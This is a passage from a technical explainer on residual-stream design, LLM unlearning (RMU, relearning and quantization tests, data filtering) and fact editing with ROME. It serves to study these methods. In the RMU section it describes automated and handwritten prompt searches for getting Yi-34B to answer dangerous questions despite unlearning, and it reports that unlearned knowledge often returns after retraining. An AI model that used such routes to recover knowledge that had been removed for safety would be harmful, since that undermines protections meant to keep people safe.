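To isolate the effect of erasing, they trained otherwise identical versions of the smaller model that add b k v without subtracting k′x. The table also includes Hyper-Connections, an earlier design that keeps several residual streams per token and mixes them with learned weights.

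| Design | Loss, 124M parameters | Loss, 354M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm | 2.854 | 2.605 |
| Deep Delta Learning, one channel | 2.848 | 2.604 |
| The same without the erase term | 2.861 | – |
| Deep Delta Learning, four channels | 2.833 | 2.576 |
| The same without the erase term | 2.841 | – |
| Hyper-Connections, four streams | 2.836 | – |

With one channel, the erase term lowers the loss by 0.013, but about half of this only offsets harm from the rest of the redesign, since the new model without the term is worse than the ordinary one. This is likely because the new rule discards the length of the block's output. Since b is below 2 and v below 4, a block without the erase term cannot write an update longer than 8, however long the stream is. Zhang and colleagues examined a model of this kind and found that the average gate was above 1.5 in half of the 24 blocks, which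 suggests that the limit was constraining many blocks. With the erase term, the update's length also depends on k′x, which can grow with the stream, so the term may help partly by allowing longer updates.

With four channels, the version without the erase term achieves about two thirds of the improvement over the ordinary model (0.014 of 0.021). Hyper-Connections achieve more than four fifths of it without this rule. Most of the gain seems to come from the extra storage and the way blocks read it. Test scores are more favorable to erasing. With one worked example in the prompt, average accuracy on eight tasks was 49.3 percent with the erase term, 47.2 percent without it and 48.6 percent for the ordinary model. Without an example, the version with the erase term (47.2 percent) did no better than the ordinary model (47.3 percent).

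Zhang and colleagues trained each version once, with the same settings, so a difference as small as 0.001 could be due to chance. At the smaller size, the four-channel design also processes about 23 percent fewer tokens per second in training, so an ordinary model could train on more text in the same time. The erase term helps these small models, but only slightly. Ordinary layers already cancel about a fifth of what the previous layer wrote, so the experiment measures only the benefit of making cancellation easier.

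### Post-norm and other ways to shrink all old content

Post-norm also shrinks old content, but it shrinks all of it by the same factor. Suppose normalization sets the stream's length to 5 after every addition, and the stream is 3f + 4g, where f and g are the perpendicular directions of two early updates. If a block adds 12h, along a third perpendicular direction, the length becomes 13, so normalization multiplies everything by 5/13 and leaves about 1.2f + 1.5g + 4.6h. If the next block adds 12 units along another perpendicular direction, the two old updates shrink again, to about 0.4f + 0.6g.

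Both updates have shrunk by the same factor, so their ratio is still 3 to 4. The component along f now makes up 9 percent of the stream's length. In a pre-norm stream, it would make up 17 percent after the same two additions. Post-norm dilutes the component faster because normalization shortens the stream just before each new update is added.

Post-norm makes selective deletion easier in one respect. Each block reads the residual stream itself rather than a rescaled copy, so a block that reads 3f + 4g can write −3f and remove f exactly.

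The difficulty with these designs is training them. *Transforming Rank* (2026) describes this problem in a simpler design, a pre-norm model that multiplies the old stream by a constant λ at every block. After L blocks, only λ^L of the embedding remains, and the training signal sent back along the same path shrinks by the same factor. With λ = 0.9 and 48 blocks, less than 1 percent of each is left. Larger updates cannot correct this, because the path from the embedding to the output passes through no weights.

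In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this in a model with 130 million parameters. They multiplied the whole stream by 1/√l after the addition in layer l. Over ten layers, this shrinks the embedding about 1,900-fold. Training failed, with a perplexity of 1,358 compared with 26.7 for ordinary pre-norm. Post-norm reached 27.0 at this size but failed in all their models with 250 million parameters or more.

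Depth makes the problem worse. Srivastava and Kanan compared designs in models of up to 512 layers, and post-norm failed from 192 layers onward. DeepNorm, a variant that multiplies the old stream by a constant above 1 before normalizing, kept improving at every depth they tried. The multiplication preserves more of the old content, so DeepNorm succeeded by erasing less at each step.

A model may still benefit from weakening old content at a particular point. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) tested this in a GPT-2 model with about 100 million parameters, on the premise that information about the current token interferes with predicting the next one. Removing the old stream completely at a layer made training worse. When the model could learn where to weaken the stream, the weakening increasingly occurred at the last layer, and the model did better than one with a fixed cut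 there. This fits the idea that old content interferes mainly near the output, but because the method weakens everything in the stream, it cannot show which part interfered.

### Slower growth and updates that scale with the stream

As a pre-norm stream grows, updates from late layers can become small relative to it. Sun, Song and colleagues call the result the curse of depth. When they removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models, removing a deep layer often did little harm. In BERT-Large, a post-norm model, removing deep layers did much more damage than removing early ones.

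Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized input of every block in layer l by 1/√l, so layer 16 receives its input at a quarter of the usual size. Late blocks write smaller updates, but the stream also grows more slowly, so each update can still be a reasonable share of it. In the 130-million-parameter model, the variance of the last layer's output stayed at about 25 instead of reaching 175. Perplexity fell from 26.7 to 25.8 in that model and from 17.0 to 15.7 in a model with 1 billion parameters. At 7 billion parameters, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50.

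This method doesn't delete updates. It reduces dilution, so old content keeps a larger share of the stream, and the lower loss is, if anything, evidence against the idea that models need to remove old content. But slower growth may not be the main cause of the improvement. Sun, Song and colleagues also tried starting training with smaller weights in some matrices. The stream still grew, but perplexity fell to 26.0, a drop about 70 percent as large as the one from LayerNorm Scaling.

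Later studies also cast doubt on whether LayerNorm Scaling makes late layers more useful. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that LayerNorm Scaling concentrates computation in earlier layers. In Srivastava and Kanan's tests, the method's results got worse beyond 96 layers.

Figliolia and Millidge address the residual stream's hidden length more directly. Their norm-agnostic design stores the stream's length and direction separately, and each block reads only the direction. The model then removes any part of the block's output that points along the stream, sets the rest to a standard length, and multiplies it by a learned fraction of the stream's current length. A given output therefore turns the stream by the same angle regardless of the stream's length. An earlier version without the removal step was unstable, because updates pointing along the stream multiplied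 its length at every block.

The design removes the obstacle to selective deletion, although it has no erase term. If the stream is 3f + 4g, a block can write −3f + 2.25g, which is at right angles to the stream, and the result is 6.25g, with no f left. If the stream is 6f + 8g, the block receives the same input and the model doubles the update to −6f + 4.5g, which again removes f. The model doesn't need to measure separately how much f the stream contains.

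Figliolia and Millidge compared this design with standard models of 18 to 40 layers, all with 900 million parameters, of which each token uses 150 million. They trained each model on 50 billion tokens. The new design had a lower training loss at every depth, and its advantage was largest in the deepest models. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, it raised accuracy from 50.8 to 51.7 percent with 18 layers and from 51.5 to 53.4 percent with 40. With 18 layers, the norm of the standard model's stream was about 120 times that of the new model's.

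These results fit the claim that blocks work better when they can control the relative size of their updates, but they do not show that the blocks use this control to erase information. The design also adds a learned gate that weakens a block's update for some inputs, which could account for part of the improvement.

### Blocks that look back at earlier updates

Attention Residuals, a design from the team behind the Kimi models, lets each block draw mainly on particular earlier updates, so no other block has to erase the rest. The model stores the embedding and every update separately, and each block receives a weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Suppose the stored updates are 3f, 4g and 12h. In the ordinary sum, f makes up 23 percent of the length. A block that gives them weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 receives 2.7f + 0.2g + 0.6h, and f makes up 97 percent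 of that length. The next block can give h most of the weight instead, because the model still stores both updates.

Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, keep the ordinary stream and add such a weighted average of earlier updates to what each block reads. This can strengthen a faint update but cannot subtract one. In models with 220 million to 7.6 billion parameters, perplexity was 2 to 8 percent lower than in ordinary models. Deep layers gave disproportionate weight to the token's embedding, the oldest content in the stream. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary addition had diluted the embedding and made it hard to read, and the weighted average let these layers recover it.

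The training runs were very short, though. The 7.6-billion-parameter models were trained on only about 1.3 billion tokens, so the 8 percent gain may partly reflect faster early learning. Luo and colleagues also report that models with Attention Residuals did worse than ordinary models at 1 billion parameters and above. However, they tested their own reimplementation, in which blocks select from running sums instead of separate updates. Other teams have had better results with Attention Residuals.

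In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ten designs with about 400 million parameters each, tuning the learning rate for every one. They made the models deeper and narrower while keeping the size constant. Going from 16 to 32 layers raised the loss of ordinary pre-norm models from 2.759 to 2.782, but lowered the loss of Attention Residuals from 2.751 to 2.718 and that of Hyper-Connections from 2.729 to 2.699. LayerNorm Scaling and the post-norm variants benefited weakly or unevenly from depth.

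Wang and colleagues also skipped single layers and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. In the last three quarters of the 32-layer models, skipping a layer strongly changed a later layer's update in about 1 percent of layer pairs with pre-norm, 7 percent with Hyper-Connections and 16 percent with Attention Residuals. Late layers thus depend more on each other's output when they have better access to it.

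mHC, a restricted form of Hyper-Connections, comes closer to testing whether removal matters. The original design can multiply an old stream by any learned weight, including a negative one, so it can shrink or cancel what the stream holds. In mHC, the weights that mix the streams are never negative, and each row and column of the mixing matrix sums to about 1. Mixing therefore leaves the total across the streams unchanged, and old content can only spread among them. In the 400-million-parameter comparison, mHC did best at 24 layers, while the original kept improving with depth.

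This might mean that the ability to remove content helps deep models. Wang and colleagues instead explain it by repeated averaging, which makes the streams nearly identical and leaves later layers fewer distinct sources to read. The original design also trains less reliably. One of its 500-million-parameter runs failed, and at 1.6 billion parameters the design no longer improved clearly with depth.

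### An ablation that separates looking back from erasing

González-Martínez and colleagues tested the two abilities more directly. Their design, Linear Depth Memory, keeps the ordinary residual stream and gives each token a separate memory in the form of a fixed-size matrix. After each block, the model computes a short vector as an address and stores the block's update under it. Before each block, it computes a query to retrieve a mixture of the stored updates, then adds that mixture to the block's input.

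The model can correct what its memory matrix has stored. Before writing an update, it reads what the matrix already returns for that address and writes only the difference, much as Deep Delta Learning does for the residual stream. A learned forgetting factor can also fade older entries. With tuned learning rates, perplexity fell from 12.73 to 12.08 at 400 million parameters and from 9.48 to 9.15 at 1.5 billion. Attention Residuals and mHC also improved on pre-norm, but by slightly less.

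González-Martínez and colleagues then changed one part at a time in 400-million-parameter models trained on 15 billion tokens. The table shows how perplexity differed from that of the full design.

| Version | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm, no memory | +0.78 |
| Memory that adds each update without correcting old entries | +0.07 |
| Memory with a simpler correction, the delta rule | +0.06 |
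| Memory without forgetting | −0.01 |
| Full memory, but each block's output replaces the stream | +0.87 |

Correcting old entries accounts for less than a tenth of the gain over pre-norm, and forgetting adds nothing, so a memory that only accumulates does almost as well. Each address has just eight numbers, so at most eight addresses can be mutually perpendicular, and the stored updates of a whole model must interfere with each other. If removing old content were very valuable, it should have helped here.

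The experiment does not rule out a benefit from erasing in the residual stream itself, since every block still received the ordinary stream with nothing deleted. The last row shows only that discarding the whole stream at every block is harmful, even when the memory keeps a record of earlier updates. The main evidence for selective deletion from the stream is still the erase term in Deep Delta Learning, which lowered the loss by about 0.01 at the smaller of the two model sizes.

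## Unlearning by pushing activations toward a random direction

Deep Delta Learning lets a block delete an old update from the residual stream, but the weights that wrote the update don't change, so they can write it again in the next run. Removing private or dangerous knowledge from a model requires a more lasting change. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain material. One widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains a model to write a long random vector into its residual stream when a text concerns the unwanted topic. This lowers test scores on that topic almost to chance, but later tests suggest that most of the knowledge stays in the weights.

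### The stream in one run and the weights behind it

Suppose a neuron in layer 5 detects the name of a virus and writes 3f to the residual stream, where f represents a fact about that virus. A developer can try to erase f from the stream, or change the weights that detect the name and write 3f. Cancelling 3f in a later block, or applying the linear erasers described earlier, leaves those weights unchanged.

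*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* describes a French-specific feature in Gemma 3, found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many separate features. Suppressing this feature stopped the model from writing French, but the model still understood French and did as well as before on general reasoning.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define what it would take to remove a fact from the weights. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949, and that the model had learned this instead. After complete unlearning, nobody could tell from the weights which of the two years the model had once learned. In symbols,

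I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the set of weights before unlearning and U(θ) is the set after it. I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This is the counterpart for weights of information loss in activations. It applies only to facts that nobody could guess from the rest of what the model knows.

### How RMU trains a model

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced RMU and a test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover knowledge close to what someone would need for biological, chemical or cyber attacks, but leave out the most sensitive details. RMU needs two collections of text. Li and colleagues used biology papers and cybersecurity documents for the material to forget, and Wikipedia articles for everything else.

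For a token t, let h(t) be the stream after a chosen layer in the original model, and h′(t) the stream at the same place in the model under training. The two terms of the loss are

forget loss = average of |h′(t) − c·u|² over the text to forget

retain loss = average of |h′(t) − h(t)|² over the other text

and training minimizes the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. The vector u has length one and a random direction, which stays fixed throughout training. The number c sets the length of the target, and α sets how strongly training protects the model's behavior on other text. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues chose layer 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. For two larger models they set c to 300. Training changes only the MLP weights of the chosen layer and the two layers before it.

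The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU in these 2024 experiments. Random guessing scores 25 percent. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge.

| Model | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

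Three older methods either lowered scores on the unwanted topics much less than RMU did or did far more damage to general knowledge. But RMU also impaired related knowledge that it was not meant to remove. In Yi-34B, accuracy fell from 57 to 22 percent on introductory virology and from 84 to 46 percent on computer security.

Li and colleagues also trained linear probes to pick the right answer from the activations of models changed by RMU. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than hide the knowledge. But the probes used only activations, so their failure is no evidence about whether the weights still hold the knowledge. Li and colleagues also suspected that RMU might obscure knowledge more than remove it, since it changes only three layers.

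### Dilution, cancellation or blocked writing

If training reached the target exactly, the stream would contain only c·u at every token of the unwanted text. The changed layers would have had to cancel everything that earlier layers wrote, or stop writing it. But a model can get most of the way to the target by doing much less than this.

Suppose the residual stream at some token is 3f + 4g and the target is 60u, where f, g and u are perpendicular vectors of length one. The squared distance to the target is 9 + 16 + 3,600 = 3,625. If the model adds 60u without changing 3f or 4g, the squared distance falls to 25, which is more than 99 percent of the possible reduction. Cancelling 3f and 4g would remove only the remaining 25. With a shorter target of 6.5u, addition alone achieves 63 percent of the possible reduction, so training favors cancellation more strongly.

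Adding 60u lengthens the stream from 5 to about 60.2, so the share of f falls from 0.60 to 0.05. Another token with the stream 4f + 3g has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the first, which rises to 0.9997 after both receive 60u. Later blocks then get almost the same input whatever the text was about.

This effect depends on normalization. In a network without it, a later block that reads along f would still get 3 after the addition, because u is at right angles to f. The kind of normalization matters too. Li and colleagues drew the entries of u between 0 and 1 before scaling, so the entries are all positive and their average is large. LayerNorm would remove about half of the vector's length by subtracting that average, but the models in the table use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract it.

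The evidence points mainly to dilution. The first version of the method that Li and colleagues published steered the residual stream in a meaningful direction, toward the activations of a novice. They then found that the method worked because it increased the stream's norm, and that a random direction did just as well.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal note from 2024, compared the original Zephyr-7B with its RMU-trained version on a handful of prompts about the unwanted topics. Their residual streams began to differ sharply right after the layer that RMU targets, where the RMU model's stream also had a much larger norm. With the vector that RMU had added removed, the model wrote coherent answers again and regained a large part of its lost score, more in biology than in cybersecurity. That part of the knowledge was therefore still in the model, masked by the vector.

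The rest of the score did not return. The note suggests that RMU repurposes neurons. A neuron that used to respond to the virus's name by writing 3f might now write part of the random vector instead, so that 3f never enters the stream. The model would then have lost the weights that wrote the fact, which is different from diluting or cancelling it. The note's first tests of this idea were inconclusive.

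A variant of RMU in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) could help distinguish these explanations. Its target is the original state plus a random vector, h(t) + c·ε, instead of a random vector alone. A model that meets this target exactly dilutes its old content without cancelling it. If it forgot as much as a model trained with ordinary RMU, cancellation would contribute little to the forgetting.

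### A vector longer than the stream

The length of the target has to suit the layer. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) applied RMU to each layer of Zephyr-7B from 3 to 31, with a target length of c = 6.5. It worked in layers 3 to 10 but not from layer 11 onward. In the early layers, the stream started shorter than 6.5 and grew toward that length during training. In the later layers, it was already longer than 6.5, and its length did not change.

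This fits the idea that RMU relies on dilution. In an early layer, the model can approach the target by adding a vector. In a late layer, where the stream might have a length of 20, the old content would keep 95 percent of its share after the model added a vector of length 6.5 at right angles to it. To reach the target there, the model would have to cancel most of the stream, which training did not achieve. The comparison doesn't prove that cancellation is too hard to learn, because Dang and colleagues used the same retain weight and 500 training steps for every layer.

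Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, makes the target five times as long as the original stream for the same text. If the model simply adds a perpendicular vector of that length, old content keeps 1/√26, or about a fifth, of its former share at any depth. At layer 7, Adaptive RMU lowered accuracy to 23.7 percent in biology and 26.5 percent in cybersecurity, compared with 28.8 percent in both for ordinary RMU. Accuracy on general knowledge was also slightly lower, at 55.0 percent instead of 56.8 percent. Adaptive RMU also worked in most later layers.

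Dang and colleagues found that the changed model assigned lower top scores to the tokens it generated, so it was less confident. They also explain a result that had seemed to show RMU was robust. Li and colleagues had searched automatically for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer two dangerous questions. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model but failed after 2,500 steps on the changed one. Such a search is guided by how the output responds to small changes in the prompt. After RMU, the stream hardly depends on the words, so these responses no longer provide useful guidance. The search's failure is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, and Deeb and Roger cite other work in which handwritten prompts succeeded.

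### Tests of whether knowledge left the weights

Further training is a harder test. Li and colleagues reported that after they treated a Mistral 7B model with the first version of their method, training it on cybersecurity text restored its score. They designed the method for companies that keep their weights private and said it does not protect models with public weights.

A restored score does not prove that the model kept the knowledge, because the new training may have taught it again. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) make this objection to several tests in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They argue that current evaluations can make unlearning look either worse or better than it is, and recommend tests that give the model as little new information as possible.

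Deeb and Roger designed their test to avoid this problem. They applied unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, retrained the model on some of them, and measured its accuracy on the others. Learning the year of one event does not reveal the year of another, so if accuracy on the other facts returns, the weights must still have contained them.

They compared three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: RMU, training the model to predict the unwanted text worse, and training it on wrong answers. They divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts by that of the original model after the same training. For knowledge from the model's original training, this ratio was at least 88 percent for every method, as long as unlearning did little damage to other abilities. Most of the accuracy on the years of events came back even when they applied RMU so strongly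 that accuracy on other material fell to 25 percent.

The test depends on the facts being independent, so Deeb and Roger also used random birthdays of invented people, which a model cannot work out from one another. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2 percent on the held-out ones after training on the rest. In models that had learned and then unlearned the birthdays, recovery was again high after RMU but below 35 percent after the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a short extra round of training is more superficial and easier to remove. Reteaching the facts during the test does not explain the high recovery, at least for RMU.

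The test can show that knowledge remained but can't prove that it is gone, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, and uncovering some facts might then not help with the others. Doshi and Stickland (2024) reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* They found that training on unrelated data, which could not teach the missing facts, almost completely restored the performance of models after RMU and another unlearning method.

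Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, can restore knowledge a model was meant to forget, without any training. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested methods that train a model to get worse at predicting unwanted text while protecting its other abilities. On average, the models retained 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget before quantization and 83 percent after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed little.

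The difference comes from the size of the rounding step. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. In the scheme Zhang and colleagues describe, the possible values are 0.1 apart at 4 bits and 0.00625 apart at 8 bits. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both versions round to 0.3 at 4 bits, and the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 0.319 and 0.338, so most of the change remains. A change of 0.02 would move only about one weight in five to a different 4-bit value. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation and notes that a change of less than half a step is likely to vanish.

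Simple rounding uses no text, so it cannot add knowledge to a model, and the knowledge that returned must already have been in the weights. But the main experiments did not include RMU, and the result may depend on the method. *KUDA* (2026), which also works by changing internal activations, reports that its forgetting largely survived rounding to 8 and 4 bits, although 4-bit rounding somewhat damaged general abilities.

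Normalization does not explain why knowledge persists in the weights. Two of the three methods that Deeb and Roger tested do not try to put a long vector in the residual stream, and the accuracy still came back. The same could happen in any network where small changes to the weights can lower a test score. Zhang and colleagues point out that unlearning usually changes the weights only slightly, because larger changes harm the model's other abilities. The learning rates in the benchmarks they cite are at least ten times lower than those in ordinary training.

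### Models that never learned the material

A developer can avoid the problem by leaving the unwanted text out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their stricter filter removed every document with two or more keywords from a list related to biological threats, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training phase. They saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

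The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed topic. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier protections. They also tested circuit breaking, which, like RMU, changes a model's activations on unwanted text. It makes them point at right angles to the original ones. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but this training did not affect the filtered models.

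Another test showed that the two approaches act on different targets. O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. The filtered models answered well from the passage, because they lacked only the stored knowledge. The models with circuit breaking often still failed, because the method disrupts how a model processes the topic, whatever the source of the information. Combining the two approaches gave broader protection, but no combination withstood the hardest test.

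This difference also affects how to interpret low scores. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original biology questions. A model that had lost only the relevant facts could still use such shortcuts, but the models treated with RMU scored only 31 to 34 percent. This suggests that RMU disrupts how a model reads the questions as well as how it recalls facts. In line with this, the filtered models scored slightly higher than those with circuit breaking on multiple-choice questions, but slightly lower on a version that does not show the choices side by side.

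Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training, but it works only for a new model. Some relevant text may also get past the filter.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers applied RMU or one of two other methods to a model that already had the knowledge. They then distilled it by training a second model, starting from random weights, to imitate its outputs. The second model learns the first one's changed behavior without inheriting the weights that stored the knowledge, so it can acquire only what the first model's outputs still reveal. The researchers tested this on one task with Korean and English text and another with arithmetic, and compared the results with models trained on filtered data, which they treated as the ideal.

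Distillation takes a lot of compute, because the second model was trained for as many steps as the original. The evidence is also small in scale, as O'Brien and colleagues note that the models had at most 500 million parameters and that the tests of further training lasted up to 500 steps.

### The evidence in 2026

Newer methods aim to make changes to activations harder to reverse. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that ordinary RMU mostly changes activations along the directions where they vary most, and that further training easily reverses these changes. Its version of RMU ignores those directions when it compares the activations with the random target, so training pushes the activations to change along the other directions. This may make the forgetting last longer, but the original information can remain in the weights even when the change is hard to reverse.

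Unlearning methods have improved more than the tests of whether they work. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) examine the internal states of unlearned models because most earlier work looked only at outputs. They note that simple further training can bring erased concepts back. The January survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists guarantees of forgetting among the unsolved problems. Another survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), explains that these guarantees are hard to obtain because the natural comparison, a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, is too expensive for large models. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures that do not verify removal.

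RMU is still a standard point of comparison. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reported a method that lowered accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions more than RMU did in Llama 3 8B and Yi-34B, with slightly better general knowledge. The paper again measured forgetting by accuracy on those questions, and a model can score just as low when it has only diluted the knowledge.

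## Edited facts and the old answers that remain

Unlearning aims to remove a whole body of knowledge, while fact editing aims to change a model's answer to one question, such as from "Seattle" to "Paris" for the city of the Space Needle. The best-known method, rank-one model editing (ROME), changes one weight matrix so that one MLP block writes a new update in place of its old one when the model processes the subject's name. Other blocks may still write the old answer, so the new update has to outweigh theirs. In later experiments, edited models often returned to the old answer.

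### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME together with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that shows where a model recalls a fact. It takes three runs:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" as usual, and the researchers store its internal values.
2. They add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model usually loses the answer.
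3. They keep the noise but restore one stored value. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that value carried information about the answer.

On 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring the stream at the subject's last token after layer 15 raised it by 8.7 percentage points. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP blocks at that token raised it by 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for ten attention blocks. Restoring a single MLP block's output did almost nothing, so the model seems to build up the answer over many layers, even though ROME changes only one.

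### The rank-one change

The second weight matrix of an MLP block, W, turns the activations of the block's neurons, k, into its update, Wk. Meng and colleagues treat k as a key and the update as the value stored under it. An edit has three steps:

1. Run the model on the subject's name after about 50 short random texts, and average the neurons' activations at the name's last token. This gives the key k.
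2. Use gradients to find a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when the block writes it at that token. A penalty keeps the predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
3. Change W so that it returns v for k and changes as little as possible for other keys.

The third step has an exact solution. Let r = v − Wk be the required correction to the block's output, and let D be the change to W, so that Dk = r. For any other key q, the block's output changes by Dq. Suppose the covariance matrix of the keys is the identity, meaning the keys vary equally in every direction. The average squared size of Dq is then the sum of the squared entries of D, so the best D is the smallest one that satisfies Dk = r.

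Each row of D must have a dot product with k equal to the matching entry of r. Any part of the row at right angles to k would make it longer without affecting this dot product. The shortest possible row is therefore that entry times k/|k|², and all the rows together give

W(new) = W + r kᵀ / |k|²

where ᵀ marks the transpose. Every row of the change is a multiple of the same vector, which is what "rank one" means. For another key q, the output changes by r(k·q)/|k|², so keys at right angles to k keep their old values. With a general covariance matrix C, ROME uses r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ/(kᵀC⁻¹k) instead, which puts less of the change in directions that many other keys share.

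### One contribution replaced, the others diluted

Suppose the direction (1, 0) represents the old answer and (0, 1) the new one. If W has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) and the subject's key is (1, 0), the block writes (2, 0). Changing that output to (0, 5) requires a correction of (−2, 5), which gives a new matrix with rows (0, 0) and (5, 1). The new matrix returns (0, 5) for the subject's key and still returns (0, 1) for the key (0, 1).

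This removes the block's old value completely. A matrix that differed from W only in the value it returned for k would become the same new matrix after the same edit. In practice, some trace could remain, because the search for v starts from the old value.

If other layers also add (2, 0) at this token, the stream is (4, 0) before the edit and (2, 5) afterwards. The edit replaces one contribution exactly, but it leaves the others in the stream and only dilutes them. The edited stream has length √29, or about 5.4, so the old answer keeps a share of 0.37.

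The search could instead find v = (−2, 5), which would cancel what the other layers add and leave (0, 5). However, the block writes the same value whenever it receives the same key. In a context where the other layers add (6, 0), the stream would be (4, 5), and the old answer's share would be 0.62, compared with 0.77 for v = (0, 5).

The standard tests of editing measure whether the new answer outranks the old one, not whether the old one is gone. On GPT-2 XL, ROME passed on every edited prompt and 96.4 percent of rephrasings, and answers about similar subjects stayed nearly as accurate as before. Meng and colleagues note that an edit works in only one direction. After the Space Needle edit, the model may still complete "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" with the Space Needle, and changing that takes a second edit.

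An example in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (2026) suggests that models also process edited facts differently. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues decoded intermediate states of GPT-2 XL as if they were final ones. For Elon Musk's birthplace, "South" (for South Africa) became the top candidate at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, the new answer, "Germany", was already the top candidate at layer 24.

### Tracing and the best layer to edit

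*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work best where tracing locates a fact, as they should if facts are stored there. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, it compared the tracing effect at each layer with the success of a ROME edit at that layer. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for editing, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

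The success rate was above 96 percent at every layer they tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain within a layer. But the results were similar with other editing methods and stricter measures of success. Tracing was also no more useful when they tried to erase a fact by lowering the probability of the right answer without substituting a new one. Across all their variants, tracing explained at most 3.2 percent more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

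Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that five or ten other layers have accumulated. In the example above, the edit would work in any layer that writes (0, 5) at the right token, whether or not that layer previously wrote the old answer. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

This is consistent with Meng and colleagues' finding that edits to GPT-2 XL generalize best in the middle layers, close to where the average tracing effect peaks. An average over many facts can identify a good layer even if the trace of a single fact does not. Later comparisons of averages give mixed results. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), tracing and editing success correlated at 0.98 across layers in the model LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing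 for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that layers chosen by tracing did slightly better on most measures than the last three layers, a weak baseline.

Traces of single facts also seem unstable. Benz and colleagues traced "Paris" to layer 16, 12 or 20 of GPT-2 XL, depending on how they worded a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. Researchers still use the method to choose layers, as *Moir* (2026) did for six models.

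### Contexts that bring back the old answer

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the old one in some other context. They put one of three texts before the prompt: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question that contains it. For example, after an edit that changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to the BBC, the prompt might begin with "Apple" ten times.

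The table shows what percentage of the time Llama 3 8B Instruct then gave the old answer. MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers, and AlphaEdit restricts it to directions that matter little for other knowledge. All four methods passed the ordinary test on every edit.

| Editing method | Summary of the old answer | Old answer repeated | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55 | 62 | 38 |
| MEMIT | 53 | 40 | 37 |
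| AlphaEdit | 73 | 68 | 35 |
| Fine-tuning | 49 | 31 | 29 |

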